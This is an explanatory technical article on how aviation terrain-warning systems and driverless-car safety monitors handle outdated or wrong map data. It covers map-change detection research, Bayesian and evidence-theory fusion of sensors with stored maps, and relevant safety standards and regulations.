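The remedies also differ. A terrain display could mark areas for which it has no data, so that pilots don't read a blank as safe. That would help only where the manufacturer knows about the gap, not where the database records an island as sea. The Cambrian failure called for a check of the limits that trains actually received, which the test train provided. Before the Smolensk flight departed, someone could have looked up the destination in the database. *EGPWS database safety risk assessment*, from the airline trade association IATA, quotes a recommended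 practice that operators periodically review whether terrain data is current and suits their routes and airports. Such a review could also have caught the Black Rock error.

These cases cannot show how often missing data causes harm, since we know about them because something went wrong. Terrain warnings have prevented many crashes, and Hop Potter's *SE001* (2006) called them "a stunning success". ATSB's *S-92 helicopter EPGWS warning during night approach over water* (2026) describes a crew in Australia who selected the wrong autopilot mode and descended below 200 feet over the sea at night. They were flying the same type of helicopter as Rescue 116, and this time its EGPWS warned them.

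### What carries over to automated systems

The Cambrian incident is the closest to a fully automated system, because software loaded the limits and equipment on the train enforced them. A driverless car or an AI agent could lose its temporary restrictions in the same way if its designers store them separately from the permanent ones. A dashboard that lists the restrictions doesn't prove that the monitor is using them. Testing the monitor after each restart with a harmless action it should block would give better evidence. A fully automated system would also have no driver to remember the weekly notice, so it would lack that backup unless engineers gave it a second source of the same information.

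The Rescue 116 accident is a less direct guide to automated systems. The helicopter turned only after the commander had asked the winchman to confirm his camera sighting and the co-pilot had changed the autopilot mode. An automated system could act on a camera image without that exchange, but only if its designers had decided to trust the camera over the map. The helicopter's flight manual included an instruction not to manoeuvre based on images from that camera.

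At Smolensk, the monitor could only warn the crew, who were free to continue. A monitor that could block an action would not have needed their cooperation. But if it forced a climb at every airfield missing from its database, those airfields would be unusable, and its operators would have a strong reason to make it less strict or switch it off.

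## Can a vehicle tell that its map is wrong?

Pilots who knew the Irish coast could see that an island was missing from their database. A driverless car could in principle make this kind of check by itself, many times a second, because its cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, scan the same road that its map describes. Engineers call this map change detection. Published detectors find some real changes, but they raise so many false alarms that one alarm from one car is almost no evidence that the map is wrong.

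### How the comparison works

A map is a list of lines and shapes with coordinates, and a camera image is a grid of pixels, so a computer can't compare them directly. The usual solution is to draw the map as the camera would see it. Lambert and Hays, whose *Trust, but Verify* dataset is the starting point for much of the later work, built a detector that works in five steps:

1. It takes the car's estimated position and direction, and looks up the map elements nearby.
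2. It uses lidar to find map elements hidden behind other objects and leaves them out. Otherwise a crosswalk behind a parked bus would look like one that the city had removed.
3. It draws the remaining lanes, lane lines and crosswalks as an image from the front camera's viewpoint.
4. It stacks this drawing on top of the camera image, together with a labelled copy of the image that marks out road, lane paint and crosswalks, and feeds the stack to a neural network.
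5. The network answers "match" or "mismatch".

Stacking the map and the image was essential. When Lambert and Hays had the network process them separately and compare them only at the end, it did no better than chance. They think it helps to line up the two pictures while they are still detailed. The network itself takes about two milliseconds, but drawing the map and labelling the image take extra time.

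*Diff-Net* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) applied the same idea to traffic signals. Its detector draws the signals listed in the map, compares the drawing with the camera image, and marks each signal as correct, missing from the map, or due for deletion. The conventional method detects signals in the image and then matches them to the map, so a signal it fails to detect looks like a map error. On 44 video clips of real changes, Diff-Net chose the right category 81.0% of the time, against 55.8% for the conventional method. This is a small test of one kind of object, and because every clip contains a real change, it gives little idea of how often Diff-Net would raise false alarms in ordinary driving.

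Both methods need to know where the car is. If the position estimate is half a metre off, the drawn map shifts and a correct map can look wrong. A wrong map can also cause an error in the position estimate, because many cars work out their position partly by matching what they see to the map. In *RTMap*, Du, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that ignoring map elements their system classified as outdated cut the average sideways position error from 16 to 13 centimetres.

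The vehicle also can't tell from a "mismatch" whether the map data is outdated, erroneous or misapplied. A detector can check only the map features it draws. Lambert and Hays's detector covers lane markings and crosswalks, so it can't check for a missing utility pole like the one in Waymo's 2024 recall.

### The first test on real changes

Real map changes are rare and hard to predict, and before 2021 researchers had no public collection of them. Lambert and Hays searched thousands of hours of driving by the fleet of Argo AI, a driverless-car company, and released 1,043 logs from six US cities, averaging 54 seconds each. More than 200 of the logs contain a real change to lane markings or a crosswalk.

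They saved all the real changes for testing. For training, they took logs with correct maps and made the maps wrong with six kinds of edit, such as deleting a crosswalk, changing the colour of a lane line or adding a bike lane.

The best detector in the main comparison had a mean accuracy of 72.3% on real changes, the average of its rates for catching changed scenes (67%) and passing unchanged ones (78%). Guessing would average 50%. The same detector scored 84.2% on synthetic changes. Another version, which viewed the road from above, did better on synthetic changes (91.3%) but worse on real ones (67.3%), so testing only on synthetic changes would have favored the wrong design.

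A control experiment by Lambert and Hays suggests a reason for the drop. They trained a network that received only the map, so it couldn't check the map against sensor data from the road. It still scored 84.4% on the synthetic edits, slightly more than the full detector, but only 54.3% on real changes. The network had learned to detect signs of editing, such as lane markings that didn't correspond on the two sides of a road. A detector that also receives sensor data can probably learn to rely on the same signs, but they are of little use for detecting a real outdated map, because that map was right when someone drew it.

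The detector may score below 72.3% on the road. Lambert and Hays tested it on scenes they had selected to show unambiguous changes, and they assumed that the car knew its position accurately. They concluded that "a large gap still exists" between the accuracy of such a detector and the accuracy needed for use on a vehicle.

### How much is one alarm worth?

Whether a vehicle can tell that its map is wrong depends on how often maps are wrong. Lambert and Hays divided each city into square tiles 30 metres across and counted changes to lanes and crosswalks over five months. Among tiles the fleet had visited at least five times, the share that changed ranged from 0.7 in 1,000 in Palo Alto to about 7 in 1,000 in Pittsburgh.

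A car meets a changed tile much less often than this, presumably because the fleet enters the same tiles repeatedly. The probability was about 5.5 in 100,000 (one in 18,124) per tile entered, or roughly one change per 540 km of city driving. That is still too common to ignore, because at this rate cars across the United States would have about 9.5 billion such encounters a year. Lambert and Hays call this figure an upper bound, since it assumes that highways change as often as city streets.

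Suppose that a car with the 72.3% detector makes one judgement per tile. (Lambert and Hays measured accuracy per image, so this is an approximation.) Over 18,124 tiles, the car would raise about 4,000 false alarms, one every 140 metres or so, and have a 67% chance of catching the one real change. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the value of a single alarm:

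odds after the alarm = odds before × (chance of an alarm if the map is wrong ÷ chance of an alarm if it is right)

= 0.000055 × (0.67 ÷ 0.22) ≈ 0.00017

One alarm therefore raises the probability of a real change from about 0.55 in 10,000 to about 1.7 in 10,000. Each further independent alarm multiplies the odds by about three, so it takes nine to bring the probability just above one half. For a single alarm to reach even odds, a detector that caught 67% of changes could flag only about one unchanged tile in 27,000, but this one flags more than one in five.

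Mean accuracy hides this problem because it weights changed and unchanged scenes equally, although a car encounters about 18,000 unchanged tiles for every changed one. The table shows the effect for three of Lambert and Hays's detectors, with the last two columns calculated as above.

| Detector | Changes caught | Unchanged scenes passed | Mean accuracy | One alarm multiplies the odds by | Independent alarms needed to pass even odds |
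|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best in the main comparison | 67% | 78% | 72.3% | 3.0 | 9 |
| Variant trained with some inputs randomly withheld | 72% | 74% | 73.4% | 2.8 | 10 |
| The same variant with larger images | 45% | 88% | 66.4% | 3.8 | 8 |

An alarm is the weakest evidence of a change when it comes from the variant with the highest mean accuracy, and the strongest when it comes from the variant with the lowest, though that variant misses more than half of the changes. A single alarm from any of the three is far from enough to justify action, unless the action has almost no downside.

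The starting probability also depends on how well the owner maintains the map. The figure of one in 18,124 comes from a fleet whose owner employed people to keep its maps correct. A car with a neglected map would encounter more changes that the map doesn't show, so each alarm would be more likely to be correct.

### Pooling evidence from many passes

The cameras in the *Trust, but Verify* logs record 20 images a second, so nine successive images span only 0.4 seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h moves less than six metres. If glare, a puddle or a badly worn line causes a detection error in the first image, it will probably cause the same error in the next eight, so nine alarms from successive images may be little better evidence than one.

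Successive images help, because the viewing angle changes and passing traffic uncovers parts of the road. When He and colleagues modified Diff-Net to combine features from earlier images with those from the current one, its accuracy on real signal changes rose from 72.5% to 81.0%.

Passes on different days, or by different cars, are closer to independent because the light, weather and traffic differ. But the detector will stay silent on some of them, and each silent pass is evidence that the map is right. With the 72.3% detector, a silent pass multiplies the odds of a change by about 0.42 (0.33 ÷ 0.78). Since the detector stays silent on a third of its passes over a real change, it would typically take a little over 20 passes to reach even odds, even if every pass were independent. Cars in one fleet also run the same software, so if it misreads an unusual style of crosswalk, every car will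 make the same mistake and more passes will add false support for it.

Pooling evidence suits a mapping team better than a car on the road. The team can wait for evidence to build up and then ask a person to check it. He and colleagues present Diff-Net as ready for such a team's "map production pipeline". The first car to reach a changed junction can rely only on its own sensors.

Several research groups now pool map data automatically. The system in *CleanMAP* (2025) merges high-confidence local maps into the stored map. In RTMap, each car builds a local map and estimates how uncertain each point is, and a central server combines the results from successive drives. Du and colleagues report that on straight roads the combined map scored 45.6 out of 100 after two passes and 57.6 after three, compared with 39.9 for the best single-pass method. Without the uncertainty estimates, the score after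 three passes was 50.7. They tested on just 15 groups of overlapping clips, and the scores measure the quality of the whole map, most of which had not changed.

Pooled data often comes from ordinary cars with cheaper sensors. Wijaya, Jiang and colleagues (2024) call high uncertainty the major drawback of such data in their review of the field, *High Definition Map Mapping and Update*. But ordinary cars cover far more road than survey vehicles, and cover it more often.

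### Building the map live, with the old one as a hint

In another approach, the car builds a new map from its sensors as it drives and uses the stored map as a hint that it can override, so it doesn't have to decide whether the stored map is wrong.

*Mind the map!* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2023) tested how much an imperfect map helps. It scored each system out of 100 by mean average precision (mAP), which measures how well the system finds lane dividers, road boundaries and crosswalks and places them within 0.5 to 1.5 metres of their true positions. The system scored 61.4 with cameras alone, 73.3 with an outdated map alone and 85.9 with both, so the map and the cameras each provided information that the other lacked.

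Sun and colleagues simulated outdated maps by deleting half of the crosswalks and lane dividers from correct maps, adding some false crosswalks and warping the result slightly. They did not delete any road boundaries, and the score for boundaries rose to 99.1. The score for crosswalks rose much less, from 59.8 to 74.1. Much of the improvement therefore came from keeping parts of the old map that were still nearly right. The improvement is useful for driving, but it is weak evidence that the system can notice when something has changed.

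The real changes in *Trust, but Verify* can't be used to test how well a system corrects its map, because the dataset contains the old map and a label for whether it still fits, but no corrected map to score against.

An error in the stored map can also affect a runtime monitor that checks the car's path against a live map, if the live map was built using the stored map as a hint. The monitor's evidence would then appear to be fresh when some of it came from the old data. A live map built from sensors alone would avoid this common-cause failure but, on these figures, would be much less accurate.

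### Has anyone closed the gap on real changes?

Judging by work published up to late 2026, a vehicle cannot yet reliably tell that its map is wrong. In the most direct comparison, Du and colleagues tested RTMap against the original detector on crosswalk changes from *Trust, but Verify*. RTMap's mean accuracy was 57.4%, compared with 54.1% for the original detector. These figures are not comparable with the earlier 72.3%, which also covers lane changes. Du and colleagues describe RTMap as highly sensitive to changes, but it detected only 48.9% of them and correctly identified 66.0% of the unchanged scenes. At those rates, an alarm raises the odds that something has changed by a factor of about 1.4.

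Live mapping has the same problem. Researchers at the driverless-delivery company Nuro tested such systems on several years of real map changes and found that those trained on synthetic edits did substantially worse on real ones (*Exploring Real World Map Change Generalization of Prior-Informed HD Map Prediction Models*, 2024). According to *M3TR* (2024), one reason is that most synthetic edits are inconsistent with the sensor data. When a city narrows a road, it may move the kerb, repaint the lines and add a bike lane together, but a script that shifts one line at random leaves everything else unchanged.

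Wild, Valencia and Jensfelt (2025), in *ArgoTweak*, tried to make the training data more realistic by editing correct maps by hand so that the changes resembled real roadworks. They recorded each change as a set of small steps, such as inserting a lane or altering its markings. For testing, they took real outdated maps from *Trust, but Verify* and drew the corrected versions that the dataset lacked. They scored changed and unchanged areas separately, because an overall score can't show whether a system updates the map or mostly copies it. Systems trained on their edits had a significantly smaller gap between synthetic and real performance. This is the most encouraging result on the problem, though Wild and colleagues claim only to have narrowed the gap.

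Much other recent work still measures success on synthetic changes. *Uni-PrevPredMap* (Peng, 2025) trained a live mapper under three conditions: with no prior information, with its own earlier predictions, and with those predictions plus a stored map. The paper measures robustness using artificial errors and includes a truly outdated map only as an illustration.

*SceneEdited* (Lin, Chin and colleagues, 2025) presents a larger test for three-dimensional maps, with more than 23,000 synthetic changes to objects such as utility poles, buildings and overpasses along 73 km of driving. The task is to repair the map from camera images. The researchers tried three existing programs that reconstruct scenes from images, on 239 scenes that each had at least one object missing from the map. The typical error was about 11 metres, so a repair could put a missing pole on the wrong side of the street.

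*Online Mapping for Autonomous Driving* (2025), a study of mapping on a university campus, calls reliable detection of every local change "still an open problem". Companies that run driverless fleets may have better detectors than the published ones, because they have far more real changes to train on.

### Cones, barriers and freeway work zones

All of these accuracy figures are for lasting map changes. Lambert and Hays excluded temporarily closed lanes and lanes marked by cones or barriers, and proposed that the car's object detection should handle them. This is sensible, because a camera or lidar can recognize a cone without a map. But the car still has to work out that a row of cones closes a lane that the map marks as open.

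The change rates don't apply to freeway work zones either. Lambert and Hays counted lasting changes on city streets and excluded highways. They also note that temporary changes are far more common than lasting ones in cities. A car's chance of meeting a closed freeway lane could therefore be very different from one in 18,124 per tile, and it varies by road and hour. An alarm is more likely to be correct where closures are more common, so even a weak detector's alarm deserves attention at two in the morning on a stretch with scheduled roadworks.

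Pooling observations from many cars helps less with short-lived changes, because there is less time to gather the observations. Wijaya and colleagues describe a common way of dividing maps into layers by how fast they change. In this scheme, lanes and traffic rules last for days or longer, while roadworks and lane closures can change within hours. A closure may be gone before 20 cars have passed it, and the first car to reach it has to recognize it without reports from other cars.

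Research on recognizing work zones is at an earlier stage than research on lane markings. *WZPlanner* (2026) calls work zones a "common yet under-explored" setting for driverless cars. Its system predicts the lane edges, the boundary of the work zone and possible paths through it directly from what the car perceives, without first checking whether a map is outdated. Earlier datasets were often narrow. One labels only two kinds of work-zone object, and another covers rain, snow and darkness but has only three kinds of object and no driving paths to learn from. The largest dataset that *WZPlanner* describes, ROADWork, has images and videos from thousands of work zones in several cities.

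For freeways, the most relevant new resource is *WorkIng* (2026), which combines recordings of highway work zones by day and night with simulated ones in six standard layouts. The real recordings have more than 12,000 labelled frames and 227,399 three-dimensional boxes marking objects' positions. Adding well-chosen simulated scenes improved object detection and path planning, but the real recordings still affected performance most, much as they do for map changes. They cover only 32 km of highway, and no single site can include all the layouts and local rules that a car would meet elsewhere.

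## When sensors and stored data disagree, which should win?

When a driverless car's cameras detect cones across a lane that its map marks as open, its safety monitor has a few seconds to allow the planned path, block it or change it. An arbitration rule determines what the monitor does in such a conflict. Several rules are possible, and each works well for some facts and badly for others.

### Five rules and three scenes

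A designer can have the monitor trust the stored data, trust the sensors, or follow whichever is more restrictive, so that either one can block an action. The monitor can also weigh the evidence from both by its reliability and age. Another option is for the car to slow down or request human input while the conflict is unresolved.

Three examples show the differences. In the first, cones close a freeway lane that the map marks as open. In the second, the paint on a pedestrian crossing has worn away, so the camera doesn't detect the crossing, but it is still in force and on the map. In the third, a freeway is clear, but a radar echo from an overhead sign looks like an obstacle in the lane.

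| Rule | Coned-off lane | Faded crossing | Phantom obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored data wins | Car enters the closed lane (false permit) | Car gives way correctly | Car continues correctly |
| Sensors win | Car stays out correctly | Car ignores the crossing (false permit) | Car brakes hard (false block) |
| More restrictive source wins | Car stays out correctly | Car gives way correctly | Car brakes hard (false block) |
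| Weighted evidence | Correct if the cones count for more than a map entry that predates them | Correct if the monitor knows that its camera often misses worn paint | Correct if the monitor discounts a brief echo that no other sensor confirms |
| Slow or ask | Car gains time to confirm the closure | Car loses a few seconds | Car slows needlessly but doesn't stop |

The first rule handles the phantom obstacle correctly only by luck. Maps don't record loose objects, so a map that shows nothing in the road is no evidence that the road is clear. The same rule would send the car into a real ladder that had fallen off a truck.

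Among the first three rules, letting the sensors win produces two mistakes, and the other two rules produce one each. But one of those two rules leads to driving into a closed lane, and the other leads to braking hard in fast traffic. A simple count treats each of these as equal to a needless pause at a crossing, so a fair comparison needs to weight each mistake by how serious it is.

### When is a block worth its cost?

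Suppose the monitor puts the probability that an action is unsafe at *p*. A false permit costs *C_P* and a false block costs *C_B*, both measured against making the right decision. Allowing the action has an expected cost of *p* × *C_P*, because the cost arises only if the action is unsafe. Blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *C_B*. The monitor should block when the first figure is larger than the second, which rearranges to:

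*p* > *C_B* ÷ (*C_B* + *C_P*)

If wrongly permitting an action is as bad as wrongly blocking one, the monitor should block an action when the probability that it is unsafe exceeds 50%. If wrongly permitting is 99 times as bad, the threshold drops to 1%, and the monitor should block many actions that are almost certainly safe.

A single alarm from the map-change detector that Lambert and Hays tested raises the probability of a changed map to only about 1.68 in 10,000. If every change made the planned path unsafe, a block at that probability would be justified only if a false permit were about 5,950 times as bad as a false block. Many changes are harmless to a passing car, though. If one in ten makes the path unsafe, the required ratio is about ten times higher.

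Ratios that large are possible, because a few seconds' delay is a tiny harm compared with the death of a road worker. But an emergency stop on a freeway can also kill someone, so the ratio there may be far too small to justify stopping on one weak alarm.

The harm from a false block also depends on when the monitor intervenes. Five kilometres before a suspected closure, the car can take another exit and lose a few minutes, but at fifty metres it may have to brake hard to stay out. A monitor should therefore require much less evidence to change a route than to make an emergency stop, even when both decisions concern the same lane.

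### Why slowing down can beat both

Slowing down costs a little every time, but it also reduces the harm if the danger is real. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a needless stop costs 1 unit, a false permit costs 1,000, and slowing costs 0.02 and prevents 80% of the harm. At a probability of 1.7 in 10,000, the expected costs are:

- 0.17 for continuing at full speed
- 0.05 for slowing down (0.02 for the delay and 0.03 for the remaining risk)
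- 1.00 for stopping

Stopping has about six times the penalty of carrying on, and slowing has less than a third as much. With these penalties, slowing is the best choice when the probability of danger is between about 0.0025% and 0.5%. Above that range, the car should stop.

It is reasonable to assume that slowing prevents most of the harm when the reduction in speed is large, because the energy of a collision rises with the square of the speed. A slower car also has longer to gather evidence. A car braking at 4 metres per second squared needs about 96 metres to stop from 100 km/h, so if it first detects possible cones 100 metres ahead, it must decide almost at once. From 50 km/h it needs 24 metres, which leaves it more than five seconds to look again.

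As part of Waymo's June 2026 recall remedy, described in its report to NHTSA, the car slows when it detects that it may be in a construction zone.

Slowing can itself be dangerous on a freeway, where a car moving much more slowly than the traffic around it can cause a crash. It is also practical only if doubts are rare. The Lambert and Hays detector would raise a false alarm every 140 metres or so, and a car that slowed for each one would be slow almost all the time.

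### Which facts can a sensor settle?

The consequences of a mistake determine how much evidence the monitor needs, but which source it should believe depends on the kind of fact in dispute.

When sensors and stored data disagree about whether a physical object is present, the sensors should usually win. If lidar detects a concrete barrier across a lane, the lane is blocked even if the map shows it as open. A sensor's failure to detect something is weaker evidence. *NavMapFusion* (2025), which describes a system for combining navigation maps with live sensing, explains that a conflict between the two may come from a real change, such as construction, or only from a blocked view.

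At the faded crossing, a camera may detect no stripes because the paint is worn. But one of the real changes that Lambert and Hays collected shows faint dark strips where someone had removed the old markings. Those strips are positive evidence of a change, so they deserve more weight than a failure to detect paint.

The stored record should win when a legal rule leaves no visible trace, as with the 10 mph limit in San Francisco's Safety Zones. An empty street is not evidence that the rule has lapsed, so the record should stand until someone with authority changes it.

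Traffic cones are physical objects, but they also mark a legal rule that the lane is closed. The monitor would normally rely on the map for legal matters such as lane closures. Here it should trust the live observation instead, because the crew that placed the cones has the authority to close the lane and the cones are newer than the map.

Some researchers build this division into the map. *D2HDMap* (2026) stores only "drivelines", which are not visible on the road, and uses them to guide a live estimate of lane dividers, road edges and crosswalks. Such a map takes less work to create and update than a full one and has fewer entries that can conflict with camera data, but it provides less information when the cameras fail.

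Wijaya and colleagues note that a map can cover the road more than 200 metres ahead or around a corner. Where the sensors have no view, there is no conflict to resolve, and the car can rely on the map, provided it is ready to change its plan when the road comes into view.

### Does a mapped crossing still exist?

When a monitor weighs sensors against stored data using ordinary probability, it can report a 50% chance that a crossing exists either because it has no information or because it has strong but evenly balanced evidence. Evidence theory, also called Dempster–Shafer theory, separates the two cases by dividing belief among "exists", "removed" and "unknown". The shares are called masses and add up to 1.

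*DS-K3DOM* (2022) sets out the standard way to combine two sources, Dempster's rule. It multiplies the masses for every pair of answers, throws away the pairs that contradict each other, and scales up the rest so that they again add up to 1. If the map supports only "exists" and the camera supports only "removed", this becomes:

conflict *K* = map's "exists" × camera's "removed"

combined "exists" = map's "exists" × camera's "unknown" ÷ (1 − *K*)

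The table applies the rule to a crossing, with invented masses.

| Situation | Map: exists / unknown | Camera: removed / unknown | *K* | Combined: exists / removed / unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No stripes detected, recent map | 0.90 / 0.10 | 0.30 / 0.70 | 0.27 | 0.86 / 0.04 / 0.10 |
| Signs of removed paint, recent map | 0.90 / 0.10 | 0.90 / 0.10 | 0.81 | 0.47 / 0.47 / 0.05 |
| Signs of removed paint, old map | 0.45 / 0.55 | 0.90 / 0.10 | 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.83 / 0.09 |

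The crossing stays in the combined result when the camera merely fails to find it, and is dropped when the camera has strong evidence against it and the map is old. In the middle row, the two sources contradict each other, yet "unknown" falls to 0.05, lower than either source gave it. *Adaptive Patched Grid Mapping* (2023) points out that the "unknown" share after combination measures how much evidence has arrived, not whether it agrees. A monitor that slows the vehicle only when "unknown" is high would not slow it here, so the monitor should also check *K*.

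Yager's rule moves the conflict into "unknown" instead of discarding it, which gives "unknown" a mass of 0.82 in the middle row. *Map-aided Fusion Using Evidential Grids for Mobile Perception in Urban Environment* (Kurdej, Moras and colleagues, 2012) adapts this rule to combine a stored map with live sensor data. It treats the map as one more source and discounts pieces of information at different rates, because some go out of date sooner than others.

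Map entries can go out of date at very different rates. If lane closures last eight hours on average and can end at any time, an entry made 16 hours ago has about a 14% chance of still being true. Lane lines and crosswalks last much longer. Even in fast-changing Pittsburgh, only about 7 in 1,000 map tiles changed in five months. One expiry period for the whole map would be too long for closures or too short for crosswalks.

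The masses matter more than the choice of rule. A map mass of 0.90 suits a neglected map that may be wrong one time in ten. A well-kept map that is wrong in one tile in 18,124 should have a mass of about 0.99994. With that mass, even the strong camera evidence in the middle row leaves only about 5 chances in 10,000 that the crossing is gone. A designer who picks round numbers by intuition could give the camera far too much weight. It is better to calculate the masses from the sensor's measured rates of false positives and false negatives, as *Accurate Training Data for Occupancy Map Prediction in Automated Driving* (2024) does for lidar.

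Dempster's rule also assumes that the sources are independent and both reliable, as *Enhancing Mobile Object Classification Using Geo-referenced Maps and Evidential Grids* (2014) notes. A live map that used the stored map as a hint is not independent of it, and twenty images of the same puddle are not independent of each other. Combining such sources as if they were independent would make the monitor overconfident.

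Stored data can also help to dismiss a phantom obstacle, at some risk. The method in *A Plausibility-based Fault Detection Method for High-level Fusion Perception Systems* (2020) divides belief about a detected object in the same three ways. A blocked or limited view adds to "unknown". One factor that can count towards "does not exist" comes from a stored grid that marks each square as road or non-road. If a non-road square lowers that factor, as the coding suggests, an outdated grid could make the car doubt a real vehicle on a newly built road.

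### Keeping the answer steady

A monitor that recalculates its answer for every image can switch back and forth. The 72.3% detector wrongly flags 22% of unchanged scenes, so at 20 images a second its answer would switch about seven times a second if the errors were independent. Real errors last longer than one image, so the switching would be slower, but a car that repeatedly brakes and accelerates in response is a hazard to the traffic behind it.

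The usual fix is to set two thresholds. The monitor might treat a lane as closed once the probability of a closure exceeds 1%, and treat it as open again only when the probability falls below 0.1%. Between the two thresholds, it leaves the lane's status unchanged.

This may still not be enough for a closure, because the space between two cones is empty road. In May 2026, seven Waymo cars drove through such gaps into lanes under construction. A monitor that detects a line of cones should keep the lane closed until it finds positive evidence that the closure has ended, such as a sign or other traffic using the lane. Similarly, a police officer's signal to stop still applies when a passing truck hides the officer.

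The drawback is that a held answer becomes stored data, which can itself be wrong or out of date. If the car wrongly classifies a lane as closed, it will hold that error as firmly as a correct answer. A held answer therefore needs an expiry time, or at least a defined way to cancel it.

### What is wrong with obeying the stricter source?

Letting the more restrictive source win catches more hazards but also blocks more safe actions. Under this rule, the monitor allows a hazard only if both sources miss it. If each source independently misses one hazard in ten, the monitor misses only one in a hundred, whereas a rule that blocked only when both sources agreed would miss 19 in a hundred. But if each source also wrongly blocks one safe action in 1,000, together they wrongly block almost two in 1,000, and each source a designer adds increases that rate.

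Some of those false blocks will stop the car in live traffic. Stopping is the most restrictive option, but it isn't safe in the middle lane of a freeway.

The rule can also leave a car with no permitted path. Suppose a road crew closes one side of a two-lane road and uses cones to guide traffic across the solid centre line. The cones block the near lane and the map marks the far lane as off limits, so the car stands still until the crew clears the road or a person intervenes.

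The choice also affects how operators treat the monitor. At Smolensk, according to the Polish investigators, one of the pilots silenced a terrain warning by giving the system a false height. Operators who see mostly false blocks learn to override the monitor out of habit, and they may then override a correct block.

Defenders of the rule have good replies to some of these objections. Following the stricter source doesn't always require the car to stop. In the coned-lane scene, it only requires the car to stay out of that lane, which a car already in an open lane can do without braking. The rule also causes little disruption when applied early, while the car can still avoid a doubtful road by taking a different route. Designers can resolve deadlock by giving temporary traffic control priority over permanent markings, as human drivers do with cones. Fleet operators can record every override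 and investigate the map entries or detectors that cause the most.

None of these replies justifies the rule in the phantom obstacle case, where the restriction is hard braking, the car has no time for a detour, and the signal comes from a single sensor. The rule is a sound default when obeying it leaves the car a safe alternative and false alarms are rare. In other cases, the monitor needs to weigh the evidence and slow the car while it does.

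### Asking a person

Remote assistance can help when a vehicle cannot resolve a disagreement between its sensors and stored data. A person can interpret an unusual arrangement of cones, check a closure notice or phone the road crew. This is most useful when the disagreement is about a rule or someone's intention, because the answer may not be visible in the scene.

Remote assistance is a poor response to sudden doubt. At 100 km/h, a car covers about 280 metres in the ten seconds that a quick answer might take. The car therefore needs another safe response before it asks for help, either slowing down or finding somewhere safe to wait. The assistant may also have only the car's camera images, in which case glare that hides traffic cones from the camera also hides them from the assistant.

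The number of requests is another limit on asking a person. At an average of 30 km/h, a car with the 72.3% detector would raise about 220 false alarms an hour. If a person needed 20 seconds to settle each one, every car would need more than one full-time assistant. Asking is practical for a fleet only when its detectors are good enough that real doubt is unusual. Even then, dozens of cars could send the same question at once during a rush-hour closure.

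### What the safety standards require

Two industry standards cover this ground, and both leave the choice of arbitration rule largely to the manufacturer.

ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as a camera failing to recognize a scene. Its introduction lists weaknesses in "heuristics used for fusion" among the possible causes, so a bad rule for resolving disagreements between sensors and stored data is a safety problem under this standard even if the software runs as written. The standard also includes maps in the evaluation wherever they can affect safety, and it covers remote assistance when that can lead to hazards. Its introduction and scope do not specify whether the map or the sensor should take precedence.

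UL 4600, a standard for fully autonomous vehicles from the safety organization UL (2023), calls for a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle's risk is acceptable. The case must cover sensor data that may be inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. The unofficial *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, by a principal contributor to the standard, explains that UL 4600 does not require any specific technology or design approach.

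One example in UL's scope statement is directly relevant to choosing between sensors and stored data. In it, a manufacturer uses its map to exclude unpaved roads. The manufacturer can't assume that the map will stay correct, so it has to argue in its safety case that the exclusion also covers quickly identifying roads that are temporarily unmarked during repaving.

In the other example, a car stops in its lane when it meets snow that nobody forecast. The manufacturer must argue, with evidence, that snow is so rare in that area that the extra risk from occasional stops is acceptable. In the calculation, this risk counts as harm from false blocks. For any rule that stops the car when in doubt, the manufacturer should likewise be able to show how often the car will stop.

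UL 4600 covers whether the car responds properly to remote commands, but not whether a human operator can control the car safely. A manufacturer that relies on a remote operator to resolve disagreements between sensors and stored data therefore needs other evidence that the operator will give the right answer in time.

How far to trust a map was an open question in 2021. *Unsettled Issues on HD Mapping Technology for Autonomous Driving and ADAS*, a report published that year by the engineering body SAE, treated the map as an additional sensor and listed "map safety levels" among the issues the industry had yet to settle.

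### Speed limits in Europe

The European Union has stated which source should win for speed limits. New cars there must have intelligent speed assistance (ISA), which displays the limit and either warns a driver who exceeds it or limits the car's speed. The system can use a camera, a map or both. According to the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021), a real sign with a number on it "should always take precedence over any other in-vehicle available information".

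That sentence is in a recital, the part of an EU law that explains its purpose, so it doesn't impose a duty by itself. But the approval test gives it some force. Testers choose at least three signs whose positions are missing from the car's map. On public roads, these must differ from the signs that normally stand there. The car has to display each new limit within two seconds of passing the sign, so a system that used the limit from its map instead would fail. The stated aim is for cars to recognize temporary signs at roadworks, though a manufacturer may also meet it with live reports from other vehicles.

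Signs take precedence over stored data only when they show a number. A sign marking the edge of a town may imply a limit without stating one, and the system then needs stored knowledge of the national rules. Which source takes precedence therefore depends on the kind of fact, with the sign used for what it displays and stored data for what it leaves out.

If a sign is hidden, missing or ambiguous and the system can't determine the limit, the regulation also requires the system to tell the driver so. The system may still display its best guess, but only with a prominent question mark beside the number.

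Such a strong preference for signs is easier to justify in a car with a driver. The regulation calls ISA a "best-effort" system and keeps the driver responsible. The driver can switch it off or override the speed control by pressing the accelerator harder, and the control may not slow the car by more than 3 metres per second squared. A misread sign therefore usually causes only a needless beep. In a driverless car, nobody would notice an absurd reading.

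Even a system that favours signs needs some reference data that can overrule the camera, because cameras sometimes produce absurd readings. Autocar's *Call for action as speed limit assist tech fails real-world tests* reports on trials by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organization, in which all three cars tested displayed limits that are not legal in the UK, including several instances of 100 mph. Thatcham warns that such errors could cause harsh braking or acceleration in a car whose cruise control follows the displayed limit. A stored list of legal limits would have caught the illegal ones.

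The trials also exposed a weakness in how the EU measures accuracy. Its test requires a car to identify the correct limit for at least 90% of the distance driven. An MG ZS passed with 91.3%, but when Thatcham scored each change of limit as one event, it was right only 74.3% of the time. The best car, a BMW i5, scored 98.4% by distance and 90.3% by event. Long stretches at a constant limit raise the distance score, but an old map is most likely to conflict with a new sign where the limit changes. The EU calculation also leaves out hidden, missing and ambiguous signs, where a good arbitration rule would matter most, unless the manufacturer asks to include them.

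Euro NCAP, which awards European cars their safety ratings, now scores the accuracy of the displayed speed limit over a route of at least 2,000 km. Its *Safe Driving Vehicle Assistance Protocol* (2026) counts changes in the displayed limit as well as changes in the real one, so a display that flickers while the real limit stays the same loses points. If a car can't work out a conditional limit, such as one that applies only in rain, it must indicate that the condition exists.

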